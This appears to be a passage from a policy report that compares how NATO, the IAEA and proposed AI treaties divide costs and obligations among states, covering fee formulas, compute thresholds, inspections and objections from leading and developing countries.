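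The percentages still have to match what each ally gains. Suppose another pipeline costs 10 and is worth 7.2 to X and 4.8 to Y. Neither would build it alone, but both gain if X pays 6 and Y pays 4. With an even split, Y would pay 5 for something worth 4.8 and would vote against it. Under such a rule, how the allies divide each additional cost determines how much they provide together.

### The 2 per cent target

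NATO's best-known rule applies to the allies' own military budgets. Defence ministers agreed in 2006 on a guideline of spending 2 per cent of GDP, and heads of government adopted it as a target at the 2014 Wales summit (NATO, 2026). Like the Oxford target for AI developers' safety spending, this target is a flat rate.

CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026) reports that three of 27 allies met NATO's guideline of spending 2 per cent of GDP on defence in 2014, eight years after it was set, and that seven of 29 met it in 2022. In August 2025, NATO data showed every ally on course to meet it that year, according to Reuters' *All NATO members hit old spending target, only three meet new goal* (2025). Revised figures in ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026) later put Czechia, Slovenia and Albania below 2 per cent.

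In the meantime, Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. The table uses CSIS's figures for European allies and Canada, adjusted for inflation.

| Period | Growth in defence spending | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2022 | 33% | 3.6% |
| 2022–2025 | 54% | 15.5% |

The 2 per cent target applied for nearly all of both periods, but spending grew about four times as fast after the invasion, so the target alone can't explain the change. Reuters attributes the increase to the invasion and to President Trump's demands that Europeans pay more.

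Haesebrouck (2022), in *NATO Burden Sharing after the Wales Summit*, studied the first five years after the 2014 pledge and found that the threat from Russia was the most important reason for larger budgets. Tight public finances kept some threatened allies from spending as much as would be expected given the danger. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, the pledges did raise spending, while harsh public criticism did not. Since the Wales pledge was a response to Russia's annexation of Crimea, its effect is hard to separate from that of the threat.

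The pattern of spending also points to the threat as a cause. Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia and Poland will each spend more than 4.6 per cent of GDP on defence in 2026, according to ICDS, while the United States will spend a little over 3 per cent. Small allies now often spend a larger share of their income on defence than large ones, the reverse of 1964. Olson and Zeckhauser allowed for this, arguing that in times of extreme insecurity a country may keep up its own defence effort even when its allies do more. Britain did so during the Second World War as American forces grew.

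American spending rose by nearly $59 billion between 2022 and 2025, while European spending was also rising. If the allies had only been free riding on one another, American spending should have fallen. A common danger can thus raise everyone's spending, while a better sharing rule without such a danger may mainly shift costs among the allies. An AI accident that frightened several governments at once might raise their safety spending more than a new cost-sharing formula would.

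At their 2025 summit in The Hague, the NATO allies set a target of spending 5 per cent of GDP by 2035. Core defence must receive 3.5 per cent, and up to 1.5 per cent can go to related purposes such as protecting infrastructure and networks. Spain obtained an exemption. The allies must also submit yearly plans, which will make it easier to notice if a government postpones its spending increases until 2034.

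A spending target also leaves governments free to choose what they buy. After the Wales pledge, the naval capabilities of allies other than the United States declined, perhaps because those allies expected the US Navy to protect shipping routes anyway. A country can therefore meet its target and still free-ride on the work that others are most certain to do.

### The International Atomic Energy Agency

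The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states don't divert material to weapons. These inspections and related checks are called safeguards. The agency also helps countries use nuclear technology for energy, medicine and farming.

IAEA members pay fees based on the UN's scale of assessments, which mainly reflects national income. The United States pays 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget and has a base rate of 25 per cent at the IAEA. For most other members, the agency multiplies the UN rate by about 0.96. The proposed budget for 2026 was €439 million, including €172 million for safeguards, according to the IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025).

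The IAEA divides the cost of safeguards among its members under a separate rule. After the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, every treaty member without nuclear weapons had to accept inspections, and most of these countries were poor. Mayhew and Kirsten explain in *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* (2023) that the IAEA's members agreed in 1971 to give poorer countries partial relief from this cost, later known as shielding, while richer members paid the difference.

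The phase-out began in 2006 and allowed between seven and 25 years, with the longest period for the least developed countries. In 2026, those countries pay 88 per cent of their normal rate for safeguards, and the other formerly shielded members pay the full rate. Unlike the Montreal Protocol's delays, this arrangement postponed only payment, and states still had to accept inspections. An AI treaty could use the same approach to give poorer countries time to pay without letting them delay their safety duties.

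The relief probably made inspections easier to accept, but for the smallest countries the sums are tiny. A state paying the lowest rate, 0.001 per cent, owes about €1,700 a year for safeguards. Access to civilian nuclear technology and pressure from powerful states probably did more to persuade these countries to join.

The total has hardly grown. Members have insisted on near-zero real growth since the 1980s, although the number of sites under safeguards has increased. For 2023, the agency needed an 11.6 per cent increase to keep up with inflation but got 6.6 per cent. Some members also pay late. At the end of 2021, they owed €81 million, about a fifth of that year's regular budget. A member more than two years behind can lose its vote.

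The IAEA shares each additional cost by fixed percentages, as NATO did with its pipelines, but its members did not choose a larger total. One likely reason is that the percentages depend on each member's income rather than on how much it values inspections. Mayhew and Kirsten report that budget talks usually stall over the balance between technical help and work on safeguards and security. A developing country that wants help with cancer treatment may gain less from an extra inspection than its share of the cost, as Y did when it had to pay half of the pipeline.

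Governments that want more of a particular service can pay for it voluntarily. In 2024–2025, the regular budget was expected to supply 57 per cent of the agency's money, and most of the rest was voluntary. APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* names the United States and China as major donors and warns that such payments can give donors too much influence. An AI inspectorate would inspect developers in those two countries most.

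WTTL's *GAO Report Highlights Funding Pressures at IAEA* also explains that the agency's policy is not to use voluntary money for inspectors' salaries, so the regular budget limits how many inspectors there are. This protects inspections from donors' influence but makes them depend on a budget that members refuse to increase.

### What an AI body might cost

*A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024), published by the law and national security website Lawfare, uses the budgets of 20 international organisations to estimate what an AI organisation would cost each year, depending on its job.

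| Main function | Estimated cost per year |
|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | $5 million to $50 million |
| Political coordination | $50 million to $500 million |
| Enforcing standards | $50 million to $500 million |
| Managing systemic risks and crises | $100 million to $1 billion |
| Joint research | $1 billion to $10 billion |
| Sharing AI's benefits | $1 billion to $10 billion |

The ranges are wide because the functions are different. The UN's climate science panel costs $10 million a year, while governments spend $3 billion on the International Space Station. Curl calls existing budgets imperfect guides and expects an AI science panel to need a larger budget than the climate panel, whose experts work unpaid and report only every five to seven years.

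For most functions, he doubts that money is the main obstacle. A country that can set its own standards, and can control exports of AI hardware with a few allies, has little reason to hand those powers to an international body.

Curl recommends that members pay in proportion to what they gain. The International Maritime Organization charges members by the size of their merchant fleets, and the World Trade Organization by their share of trade. A joint AI research centre could charge by the number of researchers from each country. Under that rule, Italy would pay more than Germany at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, because Italians make up 16.1 per cent of the staff and Germans 9.3 per cent. Curl would cap the fees and require hiring on merit to stop governments from manipulating the count.

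The rule for dividing costs would change the two largest bills. Suppose a standards body costs $500 million a year. If states paid in proportion to their computing power, using Epoch AI's figures for May 2025, the United States would pay $375 million and China $75 million. Under the IAEA's method, which is based on the UN scale, the United States would pay $125 million. China, which pays about 20 per cent of the UN's regular budget, would pay about $96 million. China would therefore prefer to divide the cost by computing power, and the United States would prefer the UN scale.

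Curl argues that compulsory fees should cover an AI body's core work even if every voluntary donor withdrew, because the body's decisions will probably upset powerful members. More than 75 per cent of the World Health Organization's budget comes from voluntary contributions, and some critics believe it declared the Covid-19 emergency too slowly for fear of losing Chinese money. Curl would also limit the conditions donors can attach to their gifts and the share of a programme that one donor can fund.

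Members that can't pay should get more time, as Greece did at CERN during its debt crisis, but those that refuse should lose benefits such as votes or computing power. Curl also lists model evaluations as a benefit to withhold, but suspending them would have the same drawback as cutting off access to safety tools.

An AI body could also charge for its services. Curl suggests compulsory audits of about 45 leading companies at roughly $200,000 each, which would raise about $9 million a year. That might pay for a scientific panel but would cover less than a fifth of the cost of even the cheapest standards body.

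All of these sums are small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that Curl says technology companies plan to spend on data centres. Similarly, NATO's common funds came to €4.6 billion in 2025, with the United States paying 14.9 per cent, according to CSIS, while the allies spent well over $1 trillion on their own forces. If most of the burden came from slower AI development, agreeing on how to fund an AI agency would divide only a small part of that burden.

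### Where AI differs

The Montreal Protocol needed developing countries because they could build their own CFC factories. Most countries can't build a frontier AI system today, so paying them to join would bring little immediate safety, although it might matter later. The few countries that can build one are also rivals. NATO allies usually gain when another ally becomes stronger, whereas the United States and China may each see the other's progress in AI as a threat.

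Earlier agreements also had far more time. Developing countries had 14 years longer than industrialised ones to give up CFCs, and NATO allies have ten years to reach their new target. In Gan's simulation, the full-speed race takes the leader only 18 months, half as long as one budget period of the Multilateral Fund. Giving some countries later deadlines worked for CFCs because ozone damage builds up gradually from many sources, whereas a single AI developer that is still exempt could cause a catastrophe.

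Governments can also measure defence spending and chemical use more accurately than AI safety effort, though not perfectly. NATO has used a common definition of defence spending since 1963, but it includes military pensions. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries report the chemicals they make and use, and scientists can compare the reports with measurements of the air. KT Press describes a case in which reported emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, didn't match the amounts implied by atmospheric monitoring. Nobody can measure AI safety effort in this way, so governments would have to rely on what developers report and what inspectors are allowed to see.

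## AI agreements and proposals: how their texts divide obligations

None of the main international agreements on AI obliges a state to spend a set amount on safety. Most call for every signatory to take the same modest steps at its own expense. Researchers have proposed much stricter treaties, including one that would ban the largest training runs worldwide and make two states pay for the body that enforces the ban. What inspectors can check largely determines which divisions of the burden are practical.

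### What states have agreed so far

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work out shared thresholds for severe risks from frontier AI. Their statement is not legally binding, and China did not sign it. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, ended without agreed thresholds.

Later in 2024, ten members, including the United States, Japan, Kenya and the EU, formed a network of AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced models. China is not a member. When the network launched, governments and private donors announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content. Each donor chose its own amount, as in the standard model of voluntary contributions.

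The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It requires its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, and it exempts national security. Each party may choose whether to apply the convention's rules to private companies or take other measures of its own. Parties from outside the Council of Europe must help pay for the parties' meetings, in amounts they negotiate with the Council's governments, but this money does not fund safety work.

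National laws add little for the states that only use frontier AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules of 19 countries and the EU, none of which hosts a frontier developer by the paper's definition. Sixteen of the 20 have provisions in at least three of the four areas studied, such as risk assessment and incident reporting. But only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law, and outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions requires developers to have their models evaluated.

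The United States and China, the two main AI-developing states, agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China called the talks an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

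The announced terms include no duty to spend money or slow development. Warnings and testing methods can protect both countries at little cost, so there isn't much burden to divide. The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't divide a burden between states either, because it is a voluntary agreement between the US government and American technology companies.

### How a common standard divides the work

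In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed enforcing a harmonised standard by having an international organisation certify states instead of companies. To pass, a state would need laws and regulators that enforced the standard on its territory. Certified states would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states AI chips. Like the ozone treaty's trade ban, these restrictions would shut an uncertified state out of more trade as other states joined.

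Every state would have to meet the same standard, but doing so would take far more work in a country with several frontier developers. How much more depends on which AI models the standard covers.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed treaty proposals published since 2023. Most would regulate any model trained with more than a certain number of floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The proposed thresholds differ by a factor of 10,000.

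The table shows how long a small group of chips would need to reach each threshold. It uses an estimate from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10²² operations in 7.3 days.

| Threshold in operations | Proposed by | Time on 16 H100 chips |
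|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil | 18 hours |
| 10²³ | Bilge | 10 weeks |
| 10²⁴ | Trager and colleagues | 2 years |
| 10²⁵ | PauseAI, a campaign group | 20 years |

The treaty's uniform rule can spread the burden widely or concentrate it, depending on the threshold. At the lowest threshold, a university with half a million dollars' worth of chips could come under the treaty after a day of training, and dozens of countries would then need inspectors. At the highest, a developer would have to run 1,000 such chips for about four months to be covered, so the work would fall mainly on the few states with large AI companies.

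Some of the proposals add a second threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could develop AI. In two of them, this threshold is 10²³ or 10²⁴ operations. Member states would then share development costs that private developers would otherwise bear. Curl estimated that joint research would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Members would need a formula for dividing the cost and rules on who could use the results.

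Who pays for testing also depends on who has the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues describe two positions. Luca Righetti assumes that governments will need to show that a model is dangerous before they can intervene. He suggests conclusive tests, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe. The public would probably pay for the trial Righetti suggests, while the developer would probably pay for the evidence Miotti and Wasil would require.

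No existing test can certify that a model is safe, as the UK's AI Security Institute has acknowledged. A strict rule that developers must prove safety could therefore amount to a ban for now, and AI-developing states would bear almost all of its cost.

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty that requires audits of models, information security and company management above a computing threshold. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. States without frontier developers would have almost no AI development to pause, but they could contribute by training and paying auditors.

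A standard's wording also affects how far its benefits spread. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether companies will follow European AI rules elsewhere. One side argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and supply the full safety documents only to European customers. The other replies that the measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, so they protect users in every country. A standard that requires only documents will therefore have little effect abroad, but if it requires changes to the model, one state's enforcement can protect people in states that pay nothing.

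### An equal ban with two payers

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies the danger of superintelligence, have drafted a treaty in which states agree to limit AI training. Every party would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models above 10²³. Developers would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ but not for smaller ones. They could keep using existing models, and the treaty body could allow exceptions for work such as safety testing or medical technology.

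The ban formally applies to all states equally, but a state gives up much more if its companies are training large models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ limit. A country that had never trained a model near the limit would give up little at first.

Under the draft treaty, an Executive Council would run the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. Council members would pay for the treaty body's regular budget, and the Council would decide how to divide the cost. All other parties would pay nothing into that budget.

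If only two states funded the $500 million standards body from the earlier example, the United States would pay about $417 million a year if they split the bill by computing power, and about $262 million if they split it in proportion to their UN budget shares. The Council adopts the budget by consensus, so either state could block a formula it disliked and could also cut off funding later.

The difference between these formulas is about $155 million a year. Each government would face larger costs at home:

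- **Chips.** Within 120 days, each party would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips and place it under monitoring. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands. If the United States used its power to take private property, its constitution would require it to compensate the owners.
- **Researchers.** The treaty would also ban research that makes AI more capable, and Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies. Paying that many people $500,000 a year to do something else, for example, would cost $2.5 billion.
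- **Forgone progress.** States would lose the benefits of more capable AI for as long as the ban lasted, possibly decades. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its technological lead.

States have helped pay to employ a rival's scientists before. The International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994, employed former Soviet weapons scientists on peaceful projects so that they would not sell their skills to other countries. The United States, the EU and Japan were among those that paid, because a scientist who built weapons for someone else would have endangered them too. The same reasoning could apply to AI researchers, although many of them earn far more than Soviet physicists did.

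The draft also gives the United States and China much of the inspection work. American and Chinese inspectors would have to be on site for every training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, wherever it took place, and approve it in writing. This would be a burden, but it would also give the two states detailed knowledge of every other country's AI industry and a veto over it. The two states that pay would therefore also control the treaty, much as large donors can influence bodies that rely on voluntary contributions.

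### What inspectors would need to measure

Each way of dividing obligations requires different information. Governments already publish national income, so a fee based on it needs no new inspections. A fee based on computing power needs a reliable count of chips. A fee based on how dangerous a state's AI systems are would require measuring that danger, and the available tests are too weak to do that.

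A minimum for safety investment would also be hard to enforce, because states could label other spending as safety work ("safety-washing"). This may be why the strictest proposals limit training instead. Training requires AI chips, which inspectors can count because they are physical objects from a small number of manufacturers.

The draft by Scher and colleagues would require each party to list its large chip clusters and update the list every 90 days. The list would also provide the figures for a fee based on computing power, but a state could then lower its fee by hiding chips. A fee based on national income would not depend on the number of chips a state reports.

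Scher and colleagues expect that intelligence services could find data centres with at least 10,000 H100-equivalent chips. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and think fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. By their estimate of chip speed, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could finish a prohibited run of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, which would give inspectors little time to notice it.

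The task would also grow if research continued. The computation needed to reach a given level of capability has recently fallen by a factor of three each year. A limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year and two after two years to give the same protection. After three years, even a single chip would exceed the limit. Verification would then have to extend beyond data centres to ordinary computer owners, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable. This is their main reason for proposing to ban capability research along with large training runs.

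The draft's rules for surprise inspections have a weakness, because the United States and China could each block an inspection on their own territory. A party that suspects a violation can ask for a "challenge inspection", and the inspected state must grant access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council, whose only members are these two countries, has to approve each inspection by consensus.

Both states would still have their own intelligence services, and the treaty would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. Refusing an inspection would also look suspicious. But if a state will hold back only when it knows its rival is doing the same, the inspected state should not have the deciding vote. The treaty could guarantee each Council member a few inspections a year that the other could not veto.

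### Ending the agreement

The rules for ending a pause also divide its benefits. When a limit on computing power rises, the state with the most chips can use the extra allowance first. A state that is behind might therefore want restrictions to last longer than the leader does, or might want to leave the pause early if it had almost caught up.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) compares ways to relax such a limit. He assumes that NATO members and China sign, and that some other states still have a modest ability to build frontier AI. He recommends a fixed first period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for developing AI safely. The limit could then rise in steps as states met those conditions.

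A limit that lasts for a fixed period is easy to verify but gives developers a date to prepare for. Companies could stockpile chips and restart as soon as it ended. That would favour the states with the most money and the best chip supply, even if everyone had obeyed the same rule until then.

Finke also considers an expert council that would decide when the danger had fallen far enough. Governments might not accept its judgement, because they could weigh unemployment, for example, differently from the experts, or be more cautious overall. They may be unwilling to join a treaty that lets outsiders decide how long their companies must wait.

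Under Finke's proposed treaty, a state could withdraw with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as a state outside the treaty suddenly obtaining enough chips to match the leading members. He chose four months because the fastest data centre construction so far took about that long. About 72 per cent of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had longer notice periods.

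In Gan's simulation, the follower still needed 5.7 months to catch up after a two-year pause. If those figures were right, four months' notice would let a leader restart before its rival overtook it. But a state could begin work in secret and announce its withdrawal later, so the notice period is useful only with good monitoring.

In Finke's scenario, states comply mainly to protect their reputations, and he doesn't assume that they could switch off one another's chips. Concern for reputation may be enough for a state that wants to keep trading with the others, but a state that expected AI to give it overwhelming power would care less. The state that is behind in a race may have the strongest reason to gamble on a violation.

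### Different duties for different states

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) argues that developing countries bear heavy compliance burdens but have hardly any influence on the rules. Specialists from China and other countries, led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, prepared the paper for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing.

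They recommend dividing responsibility according to each country's level of development, technological capacity and "governance foundation", roughly its ability to regulate. They cite the climate convention's principle of differentiated responsibilities as a precedent. Leading developers would be responsible for assessing and managing the risks of frontier models, while people and countries affected by these models would keep a right to supervise them.

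The three criteria can imply different shares for the same country. China has great technological capacity but a much lower income per person than the United States. Technological capacity also has no obvious measure. The table divides a bill between the two countries using four possible measures. The investment figures are from Stanford's AI Index, as cited by the World Internet Conference, and the other figures are from earlier sections.

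| Measure | United States pays | China pays |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the UN's regular budget | 52% | 48% |
| Notable AI models in 2025 | 63% | 37% |
| Computing power in AI clusters, May 2025 | 83% | 17% |
| Private investment in AI in 2024 | 92% | 8% |

China's share could therefore be anywhere from 8 to 48 per cent, depending on which reasonable measure the two sides use. The private investment figure probably favours China too much, because it leaves out state funding. The proposal includes no formula or weights, so negotiators would have to agree on them, which is the hardest part.

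A treaty could differentiate responsibility while applying the same safety rules to all frontier models. It could vary only who pays for regulators, training and testing equipment, much as the IAEA gives poorer members financial relief.

### Money for safety and money for access

Much of the money proposed for developing countries would pay for using AI rather than making it safer. The World Internet Conference suggests development funds at the World Bank and regional banks, special bonds, and debt relief for countries that meet targets for building AI skills. Public and private investors could also share the cost of computing centres in developing countries.

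These countries do face high costs. Africa has less than 1 per cent of the world's most powerful supercomputers, according to the same report, and relative to income per person, AI chips can cost African countries 10 to 30 times as much as they cost rich countries. More computing power could help them treat disease or improve farming, but it would not by itself make an American or Chinese frontier model less dangerous.

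A Global Fund for AI, one of the financing options from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. In February 2026, he set a target of $3 billion for the fund. Contributions would be voluntary, so nobody would owe a fixed share. The Global AI Safety and Verification Funds that the Venice scientists proposed would instead pay for safety research.

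A treaty should account separately for spending on safety and spending on computing centres. If a state owes $1 billion a year for safety but may count grants for computing centres towards that amount, it could spend $600 million on computing centres and only $400 million on safety and still meet its obligation in full.

Money for access can still support safety indirectly by giving states a reason to join. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), Claire Dennis and colleagues describe three things that leading countries could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the financial gains. Their effects on an agreement would differ:

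- **Chips and other resources.** These give the receiving country the most independence. They may also create another potential frontier developer and add to the inspectors' work.
- **Access to finished systems.** The provider can offer access cheaply and withdraw it if the other side breaks the treaty. The receiving country may dislike that dependence for the same reason.
- **Financial gains.** Payments don't spread dangerous capabilities, but the receiving country has to trust the winner to pay later.

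The draft by Scher and colleagues uses both benefits and sanctions to encourage countries to join. Only parties to the treaty could own large clusters of AI chips, and they could gain access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If these benefits were not enough, sanctions could follow. A country with no frontier developer might then be better off joining than staying out. The United States and China would be harder to attract because they already have what the treaty offers.

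States could also use tradable permits to share the gains. Suppose a treaty issues 60 permits, each allowing one unit of AI training. A unit is worth 5 to X and 2 to Y, and X could use all 60. If each state receives 30 permits, X can buy Y's for 3.5 each, or 105 in total. If X receives all 60, it pays nothing. X does all the training in both cases, so the initial allocation affects how much X pays Y but not how much training takes place.

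The treaty could give developers a reason to invest in safety by weighting the permits by risk, such as by requiring two permits per unit for a model with weak safeguards. But the weighting would again depend on measuring how dangerous a model is. Rivals might also refuse to trade, because if Y sold its permits, X would move further ahead, and a payment of 105 might not make up for losing the race.

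### The texts compared

| Agreement or proposal | Main obligation | Basis of division | Who pays | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul ministerial statement | Work towards shared risk thresholds | Same for all signatories | Each state covers its own costs | None |
| Council of Europe convention | Protect rights, democracy and the rule of law | Same general duties, with a choice of measures for companies | Each party, and non-members of the Council help fund meetings | Reports to the other parties |
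| US–China dialogue | Exchange testing practice and warn of incidents | Same for both | No payment announced | None announced |
| Trager and colleagues | Enforce a common standard | Same standard for every state | Mainly states with developers to regulate | An international body certifies states |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Audit models above a computing threshold | Size of the training run | Mainly developers and safety institutes | Audits overseen by a network of institutes |
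| Scher and colleagues | Ban the largest training runs | Same ban for every state | Executive Council members fund the treaty body | Chip lists, inspections and intelligence |
| Finke | Limit training until conditions for relaxing the limit are met | Same limit for every signatory | Mainly states near the frontier, through delay | Still needed for both the limit and the conditions |
| World Internet Conference | Manage the risks of frontier models | Development, technology and ability to regulate | Leading developers for safety, funds and banks for access | Regular reviews linked to reputation |
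| UN Global Fund for AI | None for safety | Voluntary | Donors | No safety duty to check |

For the audit and certification proposals, the table lists those who would do most of the work as the payers, assuming no treaty arranges transfers. Only the draft by Scher and colleagues assigns the cost of a safety body to particular states, and it doesn't specify what percentage each would pay.

### Objections from leading states

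An American government could object that a ban with the same terms for both countries would burden the United States more than China. The United States has about five times as much AI computing power as China, so it would have more chips to place under inspection and more future revenue to lose. President Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times.

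Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify the cost, and that governments would agree if they understood the danger. They also propose introducing the treaty in stages, starting with transparency and trust-building measures. Their reply is reasonable if leaders come to share this estimate of the risk, but it gives a government that considers the danger remote no reason to sign. Asking that government to contribute less to the treaty body's budget would do little to change this.

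China could have a different objection, since a ban would stop it from overtaking the United States through new training, and inspections could reveal how far its chip industry had come. In return, the draft offers China an equal vote and equal access to inspection results. These terms might be worth more to its government than a transfer, but equal access would also give the United States a close view of Chinese data centres.

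Both governments would worry about theft of commercial and military secrets. The draft lets inspectors review code and training data on site but forbids them to take data or storage devices away. That would reduce the risk but not remove it, since inspectors can remember what they see. A state with better methods has more to lose, so it bears a larger, less visible burden even when both sides accept the same number of inspections.

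### Objections from developing countries

Developing countries have had little part in writing the rules. The World Internet Conference cites a UN count of seven major AI governance initiatives. Only seven of the UN's 193 members took part in all of them, and 118 took part in none. Schwab and colleagues point out that five of the eleven non-member states that helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention were Latin American and none was African.

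Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a poor country would pay nothing into the treaty's regular budget. It would still have to create an agency to enforce the research ban and would need American and Chinese approval for medium-sized training runs. Those two governments could also change the thresholds without its consent. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can act quickly and that its membership could grow. They also set the lower threshold high enough for small projects to continue without approval.

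That answer addresses most of the immediate cost but not the lack of influence. The World Internet Conference proposes hearings on major decisions and a larger role for the UN. Wider participation could slow urgent decisions, but a treaty could let a small technical body make changes immediately and then let all members vote on whether to keep them. The draft already has a similar rule, under which its Executive Council must approve emergency changes within 30 days.

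### Objections from sceptics of treaties

Anton Leicht doubts that international rules can bind the United States, because its government treats control over AI development as a strategic necessity. Schwab and colleagues also report that he thinks countries without frontier developers would do better to regulate how people and companies use AI. Researchers at Chatham House, a British policy institute, argue that rivalry and private control of information block serious coordination. They think only a cross-border AI crisis will change this, and that coordination will then be feasible only if it can build on existing bodies.

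One reply is that cooperation can grow from common practice. If safety institutes use the same tests and large customers ask for the results, voluntary standards can begin to work like regulation. Schwab and colleagues add that countries can fill gaps in their own laws before agreeing on a treaty. Their findings offer some support for this reply, since most of the countries they studied already have rules on similar subjects.

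The same findings also support the sceptics, because few of the rules are binding and almost none of the evaluation bodies have the power to act on what they find. These countries could pay for more auditors, incident reporting and verification research without waiting for the United States or China. That would increase the total protection effort and make compliance with a later treaty easier to verify. But no amount of spending would give them authority over the companies whose delay would matter most.
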